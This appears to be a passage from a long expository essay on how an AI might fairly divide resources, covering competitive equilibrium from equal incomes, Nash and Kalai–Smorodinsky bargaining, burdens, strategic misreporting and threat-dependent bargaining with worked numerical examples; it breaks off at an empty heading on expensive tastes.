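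Ana does well because her tastes are rare. Two people want to sell near units and she is the only buyer, so she gives up half a distant unit for each near one. When she traded with Ben alone, she gave up a whole distant unit for each. Ben would prefer that private swap, which gave him 12.

The swap has the same outcome as a market with unequal budgets. Andelman and colleagues prove that when utilities add up across goods, as they do here, people would buy any given efficient allocation under the right budgets and prices. For the swap's outcome, near units must cost 1/8 and distant units 3/8, with budgets of 0.5 for Ana, 1.5 for Ben and 1 for Cat. So efficiency alone narrows down the outcome very little, and most of the narrowing comes from requiring equal budgets.

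Free bargaining may correct the swap, but it can still leave one claimant envying another. If Cat hears about the swap in time, she can offer Ana two near units for only one and a half distant ones. Ana would then have a utility of 12.5 and Cat 10.5, so both would do better than if Ana dealt with Ben. An allocation belongs to the *equal-division core* if no group could do better by withdrawing with its members' equal shares and trading among themselves. The swap is not in the core, because Ana and Cat could do better. But the core does contain an allocation in which Ana gets all the near units, Ben gets 2⅔ distant units and Cat gets 3⅓, and there Ben envies Cat. According to Thomson, envy is usual in the core when there are more than two claimants.

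| Form of trade | Ana | Ben | Cat | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 8 | None |
| Ana and Ben swap | 12 | 12 | 8 | Cat envies Ben |
| Group bargaining (one core outcome) | 18 | 8 | 10 | Ben envies Cat |
| Equal budgets and public prices (CEEI) | 18 | 9 | 9 | None |

"Equal division followed by trade" is therefore incomplete as an instruction to an AI. Someone has to say what form the trade takes.

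### The Eisenberg–Gale programme

One way to find clearing prices is to guess and adjust, as Dworkin's auctioneer does. In 1959 Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale showed that for some kinds of preferences a single optimization problem gives the answer:

maximize log *u*₁ + log *u*₂ + … + log *u*ₙ

Here *u*₁ is the first claimant's utility from their own bundle, and so on, and the bundles together cannot use more of any good than exists. The result holds if every utility function is continuous, concave and homogeneous of degree one. *Concave* means that the utility of a mixture of two bundles is at least the average of their utilities. *Homogeneous of degree one* means that doubling a bundle doubles its utility, so a claimant who became richer would want more of the same mix of goods.

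It isn't obvious why adding up logarithms should give everyone an equal budget. When utilities add up across goods, the argument goes like this:

1. The slope of log *u* is 1/*u*. An extra unit of a good therefore raises the total by its value to the claimant who gets it, divided by that claimant's utility. Call this the claimant's bid.
2. At the maximum, whoever holds some of a good must have the highest bid for it. Otherwise, moving a little of the good to a higher bidder would raise the total.
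3. Let the price of each good be the highest bid for it.
4. A claimant then pays, for each good they hold, the quantity times its value to them, divided by their utility. The quantities times the values add up to their utility, so they spend exactly 1.
5. A claimant's bid for any other good is no higher than its price, so they could not get more for their money by buying something else.

In the example, Ana bids 3/18, or 1/6, for a near unit, and Ben and Cat each bid 1/9. For a distant unit, Ben and Cat each bid 3/9, or 1/3, and Ana bids 1/18. The highest bid for each type of unit equals the price found earlier.

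Multiplying Ana's utilities by ten only adds a constant to the total, so it doesn't change the allocation. Squaring them can change it, because the logarithm of *u*² is twice the logarithm of *u*. Peysakhovich and Kroer (2019), in *Fair Division Without Disparate Impact*, write the programme with each person's budget as a weight on their logarithm, so squaring Ana's utilities has the same effect as doubling her budget. The squared function represents the same ranking, but it isn't homogeneous of degree one. The allocation depends on rankings alone only because that condition rules out such functions. Maximizing the sum of logarithms also maximizes the product of utilities, so in this case CEEI gives everyone the same utility as the Nash bargaining solution with a disagreement point of zero.

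Homogeneity is a strong assumption. Someone might want a comfortable life near home first and care about distant galaxies only after that, so they would buy near units with a small budget and mostly distant units with a large one. A CEEI can still exist with such claimants, but solving the programme will not generally find it.

Having many kinds of goods is less of a problem. *Infinite-Dimensional Fisher Markets and Tractable Fair Division* (2020) extends the programme to infinitely many goods, as when people divide land that varies from point to point, and the solutions are still efficient and envy-free.

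### Who gains from the trade

Under CEEI, nobody is worse off when the pool of goods grows, provided each person's total utility is the sum of their utilities from the individual goods. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2016), in *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities*, point out that under a rule without this property, someone may have a reason to sabotage the discovery of new resources.

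The same paper gives an example less favorable to CEEI. Three specialists each want a different good and nothing else, and a generalist likes all three goods equally. Each good costs 4/3, so each specialist buys three-quarters of the good they want, and the generalist buys a quarter of everything. The specialists get three times what equal division would have given them, but the generalist gains nothing, because the specialists can make all their gains by trading with one another. The paper compares CEEI with the *egalitarian rule*, which gives each person the same fraction of the utility they would have from owning everything. Here that fraction is one-half, so the generalist would hold half of every good, which the paper treats as too much.

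Tastes can also differ on average between social groups, and equal budgets may then leave one group with less of what it wants. Peysakhovich and Kroer study two remedies. Requiring both groups to receive the same mix of goods brings back envy and inefficiency. Raising the worse-off group's budgets until the groups' average utilities match keeps the allocation efficient, but it makes budgets unequal and requires comparing utilities between people.

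### When equilibria exist

A CEEI exists under much weaker conditions than Eisenberg and Gale's. It is enough that preferences are continuous and that people always want more and like mixtures at least as well as extremes. Under Eisenberg and Gale's conditions, each claimant gets the same utility in every equilibrium, though the bundles can differ where people are indifferent. Bogomolnaia and colleagues note that this can fail for more general preferences. A change in prices alters what an equal share will buy, and people who can afford more may want a different mix, so two different sets of prices can both clear the market. An AI would then need a further rule to choose between the equilibria.

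With indivisible goods, an equilibrium may not exist. *Competitive Equilibrium For almost All Incomes* (Segal-Halevi, 2019) gives the simplest case, in which two people with equal budgets both want one item. If the price is within their budgets, both demand it, and if it is higher, neither can buy it. Making the budgets slightly different solves the problem, because the price can then fall between them. Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen therefore asked when an equilibrium exists for almost all budgets, excluding only rare coincidences such as exact equality. They found that it does with up to three items, or with four items and two people. Segal-Halevi proved the same for four items and three people, and showed that the guarantee fails with four items and four people. It also fails with five or more items, so making budgets slightly different does not always produce an equilibrium.

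Budish (2011), in *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, also relaxed the market-clearing condition. He wanted to assign university courses, where each student wants a whole schedule and half a seat is useless. Chinco (2011) gives the definition in a set of slides on Budish's work with the same title. Every student gets their favourite affordable schedule, and budgets range from 1 to at most 1 + β. The market's distance from clearing is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps between demand and supply for each course, and it must be no more than α.

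Budish proved that such an allocation exists for any β above zero, with α equal to half the square root of σM, where M is the number of courses and σ is the smaller of M and twice the largest number of courses a student can take. With 50 courses and at most five per student, α is about 11 seats. The bound doesn't depend on the number of students, so the error matters less as the population grows. But when two people with nearly equal budgets want one comet, whoever has slightly more currency may get all of it. The fairness of the outcome then depends on how someone chose the difference in budgets, perhaps by lot.

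### Burdens

A pool can also contain things nobody wants (burdens), such as waste or dangerous jobs. Each claimant must take on jobs worth 1 in total at common wages, and chooses the ones they mind least. Dividing burdens behaves quite differently from dividing goods, although it looks like the same process in reverse.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues give an example with two people and three jobs. Say that Ana's dislike of the jobs is 1, 3 and 1, and Ben's is 2, 1 and 1. Splitting every job equally would leave Ana with a burden of 2.5 and Ben with 2. There are four competitive outcomes:

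| Ana's burden | Ben's burden |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.83 |

In the top row Ana gets all the gains from trade, and in the bottom row Ben does. Equal budgets do not favour any of these outcomes over the others. Bogomolnaia and colleagues' 2016 paper gives a family of examples with *n* people and *n* − 1 jobs that has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 competitive outcomes, so there can be 511 with ten people and nine jobs.

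Burdens differ from ordinary goods even if exemption from a job is treated as a good, because there is a limit on how much exemption one person can use, and ordinary goods have no such limit on how much one person can hold. If ten people have to share one unit of a job, there are nine units of exemption to hand out, and nobody can use more than one.

One proposal is to choose the efficient outcome with the largest product of burdens, which gives 1.5 each in the example. This outcome is almost always unique, but it can jump when someone's preferences change only slightly. With at least four people and two burdens, no rule that always picks one outcome can be efficient, envy-free and continuous.

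If the pool contains both goods and burdens, the equilibrium utilities are unique when some division would benefit everyone who could gain anything from the pool, without harming anyone else. One can then find these utilities by maximizing a product of utilities, as with goods alone. A pool that contains billions of galaxies would very likely meet this condition, even with some waste and dangerous work included.

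### Large populations

Some divisions are efficient and envy-free but are not competitive equilibria from equal incomes (CEEI). Suppose Ana gets four near units, and Ben and Cat each get one near unit and three distant ones. Their utilities are 12, 10 and 10, nobody envies anyone, and no trade would help. At the prices that support this division, Ana's bundle costs 0.5 and the others' cost 1.25 each. Ana doesn't envy the others because their bundles are mostly distant units, which she doesn't much want. If there were people with tastes between hers and Ben's, some of them would envy people with tastes close to their own.

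Varian's theorem about envy and equal budgets in large populations depends on such people. Thomson reports that Kleinberg, and Champsaur and Laroque, later replaced the theorem's assumption that bundles change smoothly with conditions on the population's preferences.

Zhou (1992), in *Strictly fair allocations in large exchange economies*, used a stricter envy test. An allocation passes if nobody prefers the average bundle of any group to their own. He proved that in large economies with differentiable utility functions, the efficient allocations that pass are exactly the competitive equilibrium from equal incomes (CEEI) allocations.

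In the simplest case, everyone holds some of every good. If the allocation is also efficient, everyone is willing to make small trades at the same rates, which serve as prices. If Ben's bundle costs more than Ana's at those prices, Ana would be better off with a bundle slightly closer to his. In a large population, averaging the bundles of many people like Ana and a few like Ben gives such a bundle. Ana prefers that average to her own bundle, so the allocation fails the test. An allocation can therefore pass only if all bundles cost the same. This reasoning does not apply to the 12–10–10 division, because Ana holds no distant units and so may not be willing to make small trades at the same rates as Ben.

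Bargaining in groups also leads to CEEI allocations. Thomson reports that with a continuum of claimants and standard preferences, the equal-division core contains only CEEI allocations. So the form of trade matters much less for eight billion people than for three, provided that the members of any group can find each other and withdraw with their shares. If people swap with whoever they meet first, many will be left in Cat's position, however large the population is.

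### Computing the allocation

A competitive equilibrium from equal incomes (CEEI) is easy to compute when goods are divisible and utilities add up. The Eisenberg–Gale programme is convex, so a search that keeps improving the total cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the overall maximum. Jain and Vazirani found a method whose running time grows polynomially with the number of claimants and goods.

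Slightly richer preferences make the problem much harder. Suppose a claimant values their first galaxy at 10 and each further galaxy at 2, and values other goods in similar steps. *Competitive Allocation of a Mixed Manna* (2020) notes that finding an equilibrium with such preferences is *PPAD-hard* for goods, meaning it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, for which no fast general method is known. The paper proves the same for burdens. Finding the approximate equilibria that Budish proved to exist is also PPAD-hard.

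These results concern the worst cases. The same paper gives an algorithm for mixtures of goods and burdens that ran quickly on randomly generated examples. Computational hardness is a serious obstacle to guaranteeing an exact answer for eight billion people with complicated wishes, but an AI might still find a good approximation in most cases that arise in practice.

### Honest and accurate reports

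In small markets, people can gain by lying about their values. If Ana raises her stated value for a distant unit from 1 to 5, nothing changes, because Ben and Cat still outbid her. If she claims a value of 7.5, the price of a near unit falls from 1/6 to 1/7. She still buys all six near units and has enough left for 0.4 of a distant unit, so her true utility rises from 18 to 18.4. Ben and Cat drop from 9 to 8.4 each. To gain by lying, Ana needs to know a lot about what the others want, since a smaller exaggeration would achieve nothing and a much larger one could leave her with distant units she hardly values.

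Bogomolnaia and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient rule that treats identical people equally can ensure that people always do best by reporting their preferences honestly, even when utilities add up across goods. They find CEEI harder to exploit than the egalitarian rule. Under the egalitarian rule, a person can usually gain by slightly exaggerating the value of what they don't receive and playing down the value of what they do. Under CEEI, slightly misstating the value of goods one doesn't receive has no effect, and whether to exaggerate or play down the value of goods one does receive depends on everyone else's preferences.

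The temptation to lie also shrinks as the market grows, because one person can hardly move the prices. Peysakhovich and Kroer model a market in which supply grows in step with the population and people's tastes are random. They prove that the expected gain from lying is at most proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of people. The gain would be negligible among eight billion people, but it could still be large if whole nations reported as blocs, or if the claimants were a handful of value systems.

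Envy gives people a reason to lie about their tastes. If Cat envies someone with different tastes, she can claim to share those tastes and, in a large population, expect to receive much the same bundle. *Envy-freeness and implementation in large economies* (Jackson and Kremer, 2007) proves that a method can work reliably, in a certain robust sense, in a large economy only if its outcomes are close to envy-free.

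Even honest people can report their preferences wrongly. In principle, CEEI needs only rankings, but nobody can rank every possible bundle. Ten indivisible items already make 1,024 bundles. Spliddit, a website that helps people divide things fairly, has users spread 1,000 points over the items and values each bundle by adding up its items' points. This is manageable, and tens of thousands of people have used such sites, but adding up points ignores that some items are worth more together.

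*Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* describes a test of Budish's method with students at the Wharton School, which then assigned courses by a points auction. The researchers asked students to report their preferences, worked out a schedule for each student under both methods, and had the students choose between pairs of schedules. Students tended to prefer the schedules from Budish's method, and fewer of them envied another student's schedule under it. But mistakes in their reports made the results noticeably worse, and students found it harder to report how much they preferred one course to another than which one they preferred. Wharton later adopted the method for about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses a semester.

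## Bargaining over utilities, and where the two methods part

A competitive equilibrium from equal incomes (CEEI) depends only on how people rank bundles of goods, while bargaining theory uses von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The two methods can divide the same resources among the same people quite differently.

### Nash's conditions and his formula

A bargaining problem between two people consists of a disagreement point and a *feasible set*, which contains every pair of utilities that an agreement could give them. Agreements can include lotteries, so any average of two feasible pairs is also feasible.

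In 1950 John Nash looked for a rule that would pick one outcome from every such problem. He set four conditions, which Kıbrıs explains:

1. *Pareto efficiency.* The rule always picks a Pareto efficient outcome.
2. *Symmetry.* If the problem looks the same when the two people change places, they get the same utility.
3. *Scale invariance.* Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change which agreement the rule picks.
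4. *Contraction independence.* If some of the agreements that the rule passed over turn out to be impossible, it still picks the same one.

Only one rule meets all four. It maximizes the product of the two gains, (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂), where *d* stands for utility at the disagreement point. With more people, there is one gain in the product for each. The proof for two people is short:

1. Take the outcome with the largest product. Rescale both people's utilities so that disagreement is (0, 0) and this outcome is (1, 1), which scale invariance allows.
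2. No feasible pair now adds up to more than 2. If one did, a small step towards it from (1, 1) would raise the product.
3. Enlarge the feasible set into a symmetric one in which no pair adds up to more than 2. Efficiency and symmetry together pick (1, 1).
4. Go back to the original set. It still contains (1, 1), so contraction independence keeps that outcome.

The fourth condition is the controversial one. Suppose the agreements that turn out to be impossible were all very good for Ben. Under Nash's rule the bargain stays the same, though Ben could reasonably say that it should reflect the loss of his best prospects, or Ana could say that he should settle for less because he now has less to hope for.

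In 1975 Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed a rule that responds to such changes. A person's *aspiration* is the most they could get from an agreement that leaves the other person no worse off than disagreement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each person the same fraction of the distance from disagreement to aspiration, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Instead of contraction independence, it satisfies a condition that Nash's rule can violate. If new agreements become possible and one person's aspiration stays the same, the other person must not end up worse off.

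### Who takes the gain from trade

Suppose Ana and Ben share ten near units and ten distant ones. Ana's utility is 3N + D, so a near unit is worth three distant ones to her. Ben's is N + D, so he values both kinds equally. Equal division gives Ana a utility of 20 and Ben a utility of 10.

In a market where Ana and Ben each have a budget of 1, near and distant units both cost 1/10. Ana buys all the near units and Ben buys all the distant ones, which gives them utilities of 30 and 10. Ana gets the whole gain from trade because the market price is one for one, a rate at which Ben is willing to swap but gains nothing.

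Now suppose Ana and Ben bargain, with equal division as the disagreement point. If Ben gets all the distant units and *n* of the near ones, Ana's gain over equal division is 10 − 3*n* and Ben's is *n*. The product of their gains is largest when *n* is 1⅔, which gives Ana a utility of 25 and Ben 11⅔. In effect, Ana trades one and a half distant units for each near one.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the same result. The most Ana could get without hurting Ben is 30, and the most Ben could get without hurting Ana is 13⅓. Each receives half of their possible gain, so Ana ends up with 25 and Ben with 11⅔. When the efficient outcomes between two people lie on a straight line, as they do here, both rules give the midpoint of the part that neither person would refuse.

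| Method | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 20 | 10 |
| CEEI | 30 | 10 |
| Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky, from equal division | 25 | 11⅔ |

Tossing a coin to decide who dictates the terms would also give these figures on average. Provided that the other person must still be willing to take part, the result is 30 and 10 if Ana dictates, and 20 and 13⅓ if Ben does. Salamanca's *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game* builds a theory of bargaining on the idea that each person should have the same chance of dictating under this condition.

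Most people will probably feel that Ben deserves something, since Ana could not have gained without him. But he gave up nothing in the market that he wanted to keep, and he fails to gain only because he is so easily pleased, like the generalist who liked three goods equally and gained nothing from CEEI.

### What caution costs

In a second example, Ana and Ben have equal claims to 100 units of a single resource. Ana's utility is the number of units she gets, *x*, and Ben's is the square root of the number he gets. Both want as much of the resource as possible and have nothing else to trade for it, so CEEI leaves them with 50 each.

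The square root does matter for bargaining, because it means that Ben dislikes risk. He would accept 25 units for certain in place of a 50 per cent chance of all 100. If both get nothing when they disagree, Nash's rule maximizes *x* times the square root of 100 − *x*, which gives Ana 66⅔ units and Ben 33⅓. At 50–50, moving one unit from Ben to Ana would raise her utility by 2 per cent and lower his by only about 1 per cent, so the product of their utilities would rise.

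The same numbers appear in Kıbrıs's example of a country negotiating its tariff with the European Union. When both sides are risk-neutral, they settle on a tariff halfway between the two extremes. If the country's utility becomes the square root of the tariff, the agreed tariff drops to a third of the way up from the lower extreme. In general, Nash's rule gives a person more when the other becomes more risk-averse. So does the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which would give Ana about 62 units and Ben 38.

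Another possible disagreement point is a coin toss for everything, like the lottery in Bostrom's original moral parliament. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt also discuss it as a starting point for bargaining among moral theories. The toss has a utility of 50 for Ana and 5 for Ben, who would get the same utility from 25 certain units. So although their chances are equal, Ben bargains as if he started with half as much as Ana. From this starting point, Nash's rule gives her about 63 units and him about 37.

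| Method | Ana's units | Ben's units |
|---|---|---|
| CEEI | 50 | 50 |
| Nash, if disagreement leaves both with nothing | 66⅔ | 33⅓ |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, from the same start | 62 | 38 |
| Nash, if disagreement means a coin toss for everything | 63 | 37 |
| Nash, if disagreement means equal division | 50 | 50 |

The bargaining figures are plausible as a prediction, since someone who is afraid of ending up with nothing will usually accept worse terms. They are harder to defend as a standard of fairness, because Ben's claim to the resource was as good as Ana's, and he faces no risk in a hypothetical bargain worked out by an AI. Nash's rule also gives no basis for arguing that the last units do less for Ben than for Ana, because it treats the unit of each person's utility as arbitrary.

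Kıbrıs reports a result that Lloyd Shapley published in 1969 about bargaining rules for two people that ignore risk and use only each person's ranking. If relabelling utilities without changing either ranking must leave the agreement unchanged, the only possible rules are dictatorship and permanent disagreement. CEEI avoids this result because it works with the goods, which a list of utilities leaves out. de Clippel (2009) restates Nash's conditions in terms of goods and lotteries, with one more condition about preferences over impossible alternatives. This answers the worry that Nash's solution rests on arbitrary numbers, but it doesn't help Ben, because the solution still depends on his preferences over lotteries.

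In real negotiations Ben might defend himself by pretending to be less cautious about risk than he is. Kıbrıs describes the case where people know each other's rankings but not each other's attitudes to risk. Under Nash's rule, each person's best strategy is then to claim the least cautious attitude that fits their ranking, whatever the other person claims. With a single good, both claim to be neutral about risk and divide it equally. When rankings are private too, the equilibria in which two people claim linear utilities correspond closely to the outcomes of a market that starts from equal division. People who misreport strategically can therefore end up close to the division CEEI would have given them. An AI that could tell Ben was pretending would take this defence away and give him 33⅓ units.

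### When the methods agree

In the first example, Nash's rule gives the market outcome if disagreement leaves both people with nothing. Utilities of 30 and 10 have a product of 300, and no other division gives a higher one. This is an instance of the Eisenberg–Gale result that CEEI maximizes the Nash product measured from zero under certain conditions, the most important being that doubling a bundle doubles its utility.

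*Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (Garg, Tao and Végh, 2024) explains the agreement by comparing two kinds of buyer. One has a fixed budget and buys the best bundle they can afford. The other has no fixed budget and maximizes log utility minus spending. An allocation with the largest Nash product gives each person what the second kind of buyer would choose at suitable prices. If doubling a bundle doubles its utility, this buyer always spends 1, and so buys the same things as a buyer with a fixed budget of 1. With his square-root utility, Ben spends only ½, as if he had half of Ana's budget, and ends up with half as much as she does.

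Garg and colleagues also measure how much the two methods can differ when the condition fails. The geometric mean of everyone's utilities in a market equilibrium is always at least 69 per cent of the highest possible value. For a wide class of preferences, including all those in which the utilities of different goods add up, maximizing the product gives everyone at least half the utility they would get in any market equilibrium. Without such a restriction, a person's utility in a market equilibrium can be much more than twice what maximizing the product gives them. Maximizing the product also has practical advantages, since the maximum is easy to compute for any concave utilities and determines everyone's utility uniquely, whereas there may be several market equilibria.

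A person guaranteed half the utility can still receive far less than half the resources. Suppose Ben is much more cautious, and his utility from the 100 units is the tenth root of his share. Nash's rule from zero would give him only 9 units, compared with 50 in the market. But 9 units give him 84 per cent of the utility he would get from 50, so the guarantee holds easily even though he loses more than four-fifths of his share.

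The two methods can also disagree when each person must receive exactly one item, but people can divide the chances of getting each item. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (Aziz and Brown, 2020) gives an example with two items. Ana values them at 3 and 2, and Ben values them at 1 and 0. If they buy chances with equal budgets, each gets a 50 per cent chance of each item. But the product of their utilities is largest when Ben is certain to get the first item and Ana the second. Subtracting 2 from both of Ana's values doesn't change her preferences among lotteries, because she always gets one item, but the product is then largest when each person has a 50 per cent chance of each item. Measuring utilities from zero is therefore meaningful only if zero stands for an outcome, such as getting nothing, that everyone has agreed to start from.

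A similar link holds for collective choices, where everyone shares the same outcome. In a *Lindahl equilibrium*, each person faces their own prices for the possible outcomes, and at those prices everyone chooses the same outcome. *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (2020) proves that, if budgets are equal, the utilities in any such equilibrium are the Nash solution of some bargaining problem, though that problem may be larger than the one people actually face.

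### Equal division as the disagreement point

A hybrid of the two methods uses equal division as the disagreement point for Nash's rule. It gives each claimant an equal share of the resources, calculates what that share is worth to them, and then maximizes the product of the claimants' gains over those values. In *Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game*, Vazirani (2010) studies the general version, in which people may start with any endowments.

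Vazirani also describes a use for Nash bargaining in mobile networks, where a base station has to divide connection time among its users. Engineers had been maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the users' utilities, as in the Eisenberg–Gale programme, but this sometimes gave a user an unacceptably poor connection. So they let each user set a minimum utility and maximized the sum of the logarithms of the users' gains above their minimums. This is equivalent to maximizing the Nash product with those minimums as the disagreement point.

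The hybrid is efficient, and nobody ends up worse off than with an equal share. It gives Ben part of the gain in the first example and leaves both people with 50 units in the second. It would also help the generalist, whose share of each good would rise from a quarter to three-eighths, while each specialist's share of their favourite good would fall from three-quarters to five-eighths.

Caution still leaves a person with less, but the loss is much smaller because caution affects only how people divide the gains. Suppose that in the first example Ben's utility were the square root of N + D. He would finish with 11.64 units in total, compared with 11.67 when he is neutral about risk. The coin toss does not protect a cautious person in this way, because it is equivalent to equal division only when a person values half of everything exactly as much as a 50 per cent chance of everything. Ana does,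 but a cautious Ben does not.

The hybrid gives up equal budgets. Its outcome can still be described as a market, with prices at which everyone buys what they like best, but Vazirani's version of that market has flexible budgets. A person with utility *u*, whose endowment was worth *d* to them, spends *u*/(*u* − *d*), so people who gain little compared with what their equal share was worth to them get larger budgets. In the first example, Ana spends 5 and Ben spends 7.

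Unequal budgets can bring back envy once there are three claimants. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cat each start with three near units and nine distant ones. Ana wants only near units, Cat wants only distant ones, and Ben likes both equally. Their shares are worth 3, 12 and 9 to Ana, Ben and Cat respectively. The product of gains is largest when each of them gains 4:

| Claimant | Under the hybrid | Under CEEI |
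|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 near | 9 near |
| Ben | 2 near, 14 distant | 13½ distant |
| Cat | 13 distant | 13½ distant |

Cat prefers Ben's bundle, which contains one more distant unit than hers. He got the extra unit because he liked his original share more, which seems a poor reason to give him a larger budget. Aziz and Brown find the same weakness when each person receives one item. Even if people only sort the items into acceptable and unacceptable, Nash bargaining can cause envy, and people can gain by misreporting what they want.

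In a larger population, the hybrid's terms may also give groups a reason to leave. Suppose there are four people with Ana's tastes from the first example and four with Ben's, each holding five near and five distant units. The hybrid again gives each Ana a utility of 25 and each Ben 11⅔. But four Anas and three Bens could withdraw, taking their 35 near and 35 distant units with them. If the Anas took all the near units and the Bens all the distant ones, each Ben would still have a utility of 11⅔, and each Ana would have 26¼. The Anas could then give the Bens a little of their gain, leaving everyone in the group better off than under the hybrid. The remaining Ben would have to offer better terms to get back in. Such competition pushes the outcome towards CEEI, so someone would have to enforce the hybrid's terms, or an AI would have to compute the outcome without letting groups withdraw.

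### Dividing by what each side could win

Some methods of combining utilities add them on a common scale instead of multiplying gains. In *Gains from trade*, Stuart Armstrong imagined a meeting between a republic that spans a galaxy and a slug that may own one leaf. If each party's utility runs from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best, and an arbitrator maximizes the sum, much of the galaxy's industry goes to pleasing the slug. Armstrong thought the republic would never accept this.

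Armstrong proposed setting each side's utility to 0 at the outcome without a deal and to 1 at the outcome it would choose if it controlled both sides' decisions. Both sides then maximize the sum of their utilities. The republic can gain at most a leaf, so scaling that gain to 1 multiplies its utilities by an enormous number. The slug could gain a galaxy, so its utilities shrink. The republic's wishes therefore dominate, as he intended.

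In the discussion under *Gains from trade*, Wei Dai showed what this can do to two people with equal endowments. Alice and Bob each own one unit of a resource, and Alice's utility is the amount she has. So is Bob's up to one unit. After that, each further unit adds only 1/9 to his utility, and beyond 1.9 units he gains nothing more. The calculation goes as follows:

1. If Alice controlled everything, she would gain one unit, worth 1 to her. Her utilities stay as they are.
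2. If Bob controlled everything, he would gain only 0.1. To stretch that to 1, the rule multiplies his utilities by 10.
3. Between 1 and 1.9 units, each extra unit for Bob now counts for 10/9, and each unit Alice loses counts for 1.
4. The sum keeps rising until Bob has 1.9 of the two units and Alice has 0.1.

Bob gets nearly everything because he benefits so little from it. Under CEEI, or under Nash's rule starting from either nothing or equal division, they would each keep one unit.

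In Wei Dai's second example, both people have linear utility, and one owns slightly more than the other. The person who owns more has slightly less to gain, so the rule scales their utility up more and gives them everything. If the other person had owned slightly more instead, that person would have received everything. If both own exactly the same amount, the rule is indifferent among all splits.

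Armstrong accepted the calculations. He replied that maximizing a sum usually picks one end of a straight line, and that people who don't know whom they will meet should expect to win more from such deals than they lose. A commenter pointed out that this depends on whom they expect to meet. If Alice is equally likely to meet someone slightly richer or someone who owns almost nothing, she has an even chance of losing everything or gaining a little. Other readers noticed that the rule would reward people for making themselves care less about things they don't own.

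Armstrong also offered a version that allows only deals that leave nobody worse off than no deal would. Under that version, Alice would keep her unit. Equal endowments protect people only if the method that follows lets them refuse to give up what they have. Both the market and Nash's rule, when it starts from equal division, allow this.

### Threats

So far the disagreement point has been fixed, such as nothing, a coin toss or an equal share. In much of bargaining theory it depends on what the parties would do to each other if talks failed, so a party can get a better deal by being able to harm the others.

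Suppose in the first example Ben acquires a device that could destroy everything Ana owns without any loss to himself. If he threatens to use it unless they agree, the disagreement point moves from (20, 10) to (0, 10). Nash's rule now gives them 15 each. Ben gains 3⅓ without using the device, and Ana gets less than the 20 her equal share was worth. Under CEEI the device has no effect, because prices and budgets depend only on the goods and what people want to buy.

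Diffractor discusses this problem in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* for the *CoCo* ("cooperative–competitive") *value*, a solution for games in which the parties can pay each other. The disagreement point is what would happen if each side tried to maximize its own payoff minus the other's. The parties agree to do whatever produces the most money in total, and split the improvement over that point equally. If one party gains access to an action that it doesn't care about but that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, it can demand $500. Everyone therefore has a reason to invent worse and worse weapons, even if nobody means to use them.

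Diffractor's first suggestion is to count only what the parties would want to do if talks failed. The fallback would be a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a shared random signal tells each party how to act and nobody can gain by disobeying while the others obey. If using the device left Ben even slightly worse off, he would have no reason to use it after talks had failed, so the threat would not count. If using it made no difference to him, the threat would be harder to rule out, because both using the device and leaving it alone could be part of an equilibrium. Diffractor acknowledges that there are usually many correlated equilibria, with no obvious way to choose a fair one, and that it is unclear how to extend the method to more than two parties.

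Readers also objected that a party who can commit in advance might sensibly commit to carrying out a costly threat, so such threats may not be empty. Another objection was that people would have a new reason to change their preferences before bargaining began. If Ben came to enjoy Ana's losses, using the device would truly be his best response.

Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value (for "random-order surplus extraction"), drops the shared fallback. With two parties, chance decides who moves first. The first party assumes that the other will simply do what is best for itself, and gives it just enough to cooperate instead. The second party then offers a still better joint plan and keeps whatever that adds. Suppose Ben can burn $1,000 of Ana's money whatever she does. Burning it lowers both the total they can achieve together and what Ana would get on her own by $1,000, so Ben can't extract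 any more from her. Diffractor proves that adding unconditional threats of this kind leaves everyone's value unchanged, with any number of parties.

Conditional threats still work to some extent. Ben could set his device to go off only if Ana does something that doesn't favour him. Diffractor found that the payoff from such a threat depends on what Ben could win by it and no longer on how much it would hurt Ana, so Ben still has an incentive to have a weapon, but not to make it more harmful.

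Ana could also defend herself by refusing to respond to threats. If Ben knows that she never gives in, he gains nothing by threatening her. But one comment on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* argues that the two sides face much the same choice. Ana would like to be known for refusing whatever Ben threatens, and Ben would like to be known for carrying on with threats even when she refuses. It is not obvious why her commitment should come first.

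Fixed endowments deal with Ben's device more simply. If the disagreement point is what each person's equal share is worth to them when nobody interferes with it, building a weapon doesn't change that point, so Ben gains no bargaining advantage from being able to destroy Ana's share. For this to hold in practice, someone has to protect the shares, or an AI has to pursue the computed outcome whatever Ben threatens.

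Some leverage survives even then. Ben can still refuse to trade, which is his right as an owner, and a large bloc that refuses together can move prices in its favour. Someone who can stop the AI from being built can also demand more than an equal share before the division. The hardest cases are those in which a person can do harm using only their own share. If Ben may use his ten units to create something that Ana finds horrifying, then how much her share is worth to her depends on what he does with his, and a list of who owns what no longer determines the disagreement point.

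## Whether fairness should be judged by resources or by utilities

Even when nobody makes threats, someone has to decide whether an equal start means equal resources or equal wellbeing. Suppose Ana and Ben share 100 units of a single resource. Ana gets one point of wellbeing from each unit, while Ben needs four units for a point. If each gets 50 units, Ana has 50 points and Ben has 12.5. To make them equally well off, an AI would have to give Ana 20 units and Ben 80, for 20 points each.

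Defenders of equal resources would stop at 50–50, and their case rests on three premises:

1. People should bear the cost of their own tastes.
2. Nobody can compare one person's utility with another's without an assumption that goes beyond their preferences.
3. A person's attitude to risk should not shrink their share.

### Expensive tastes

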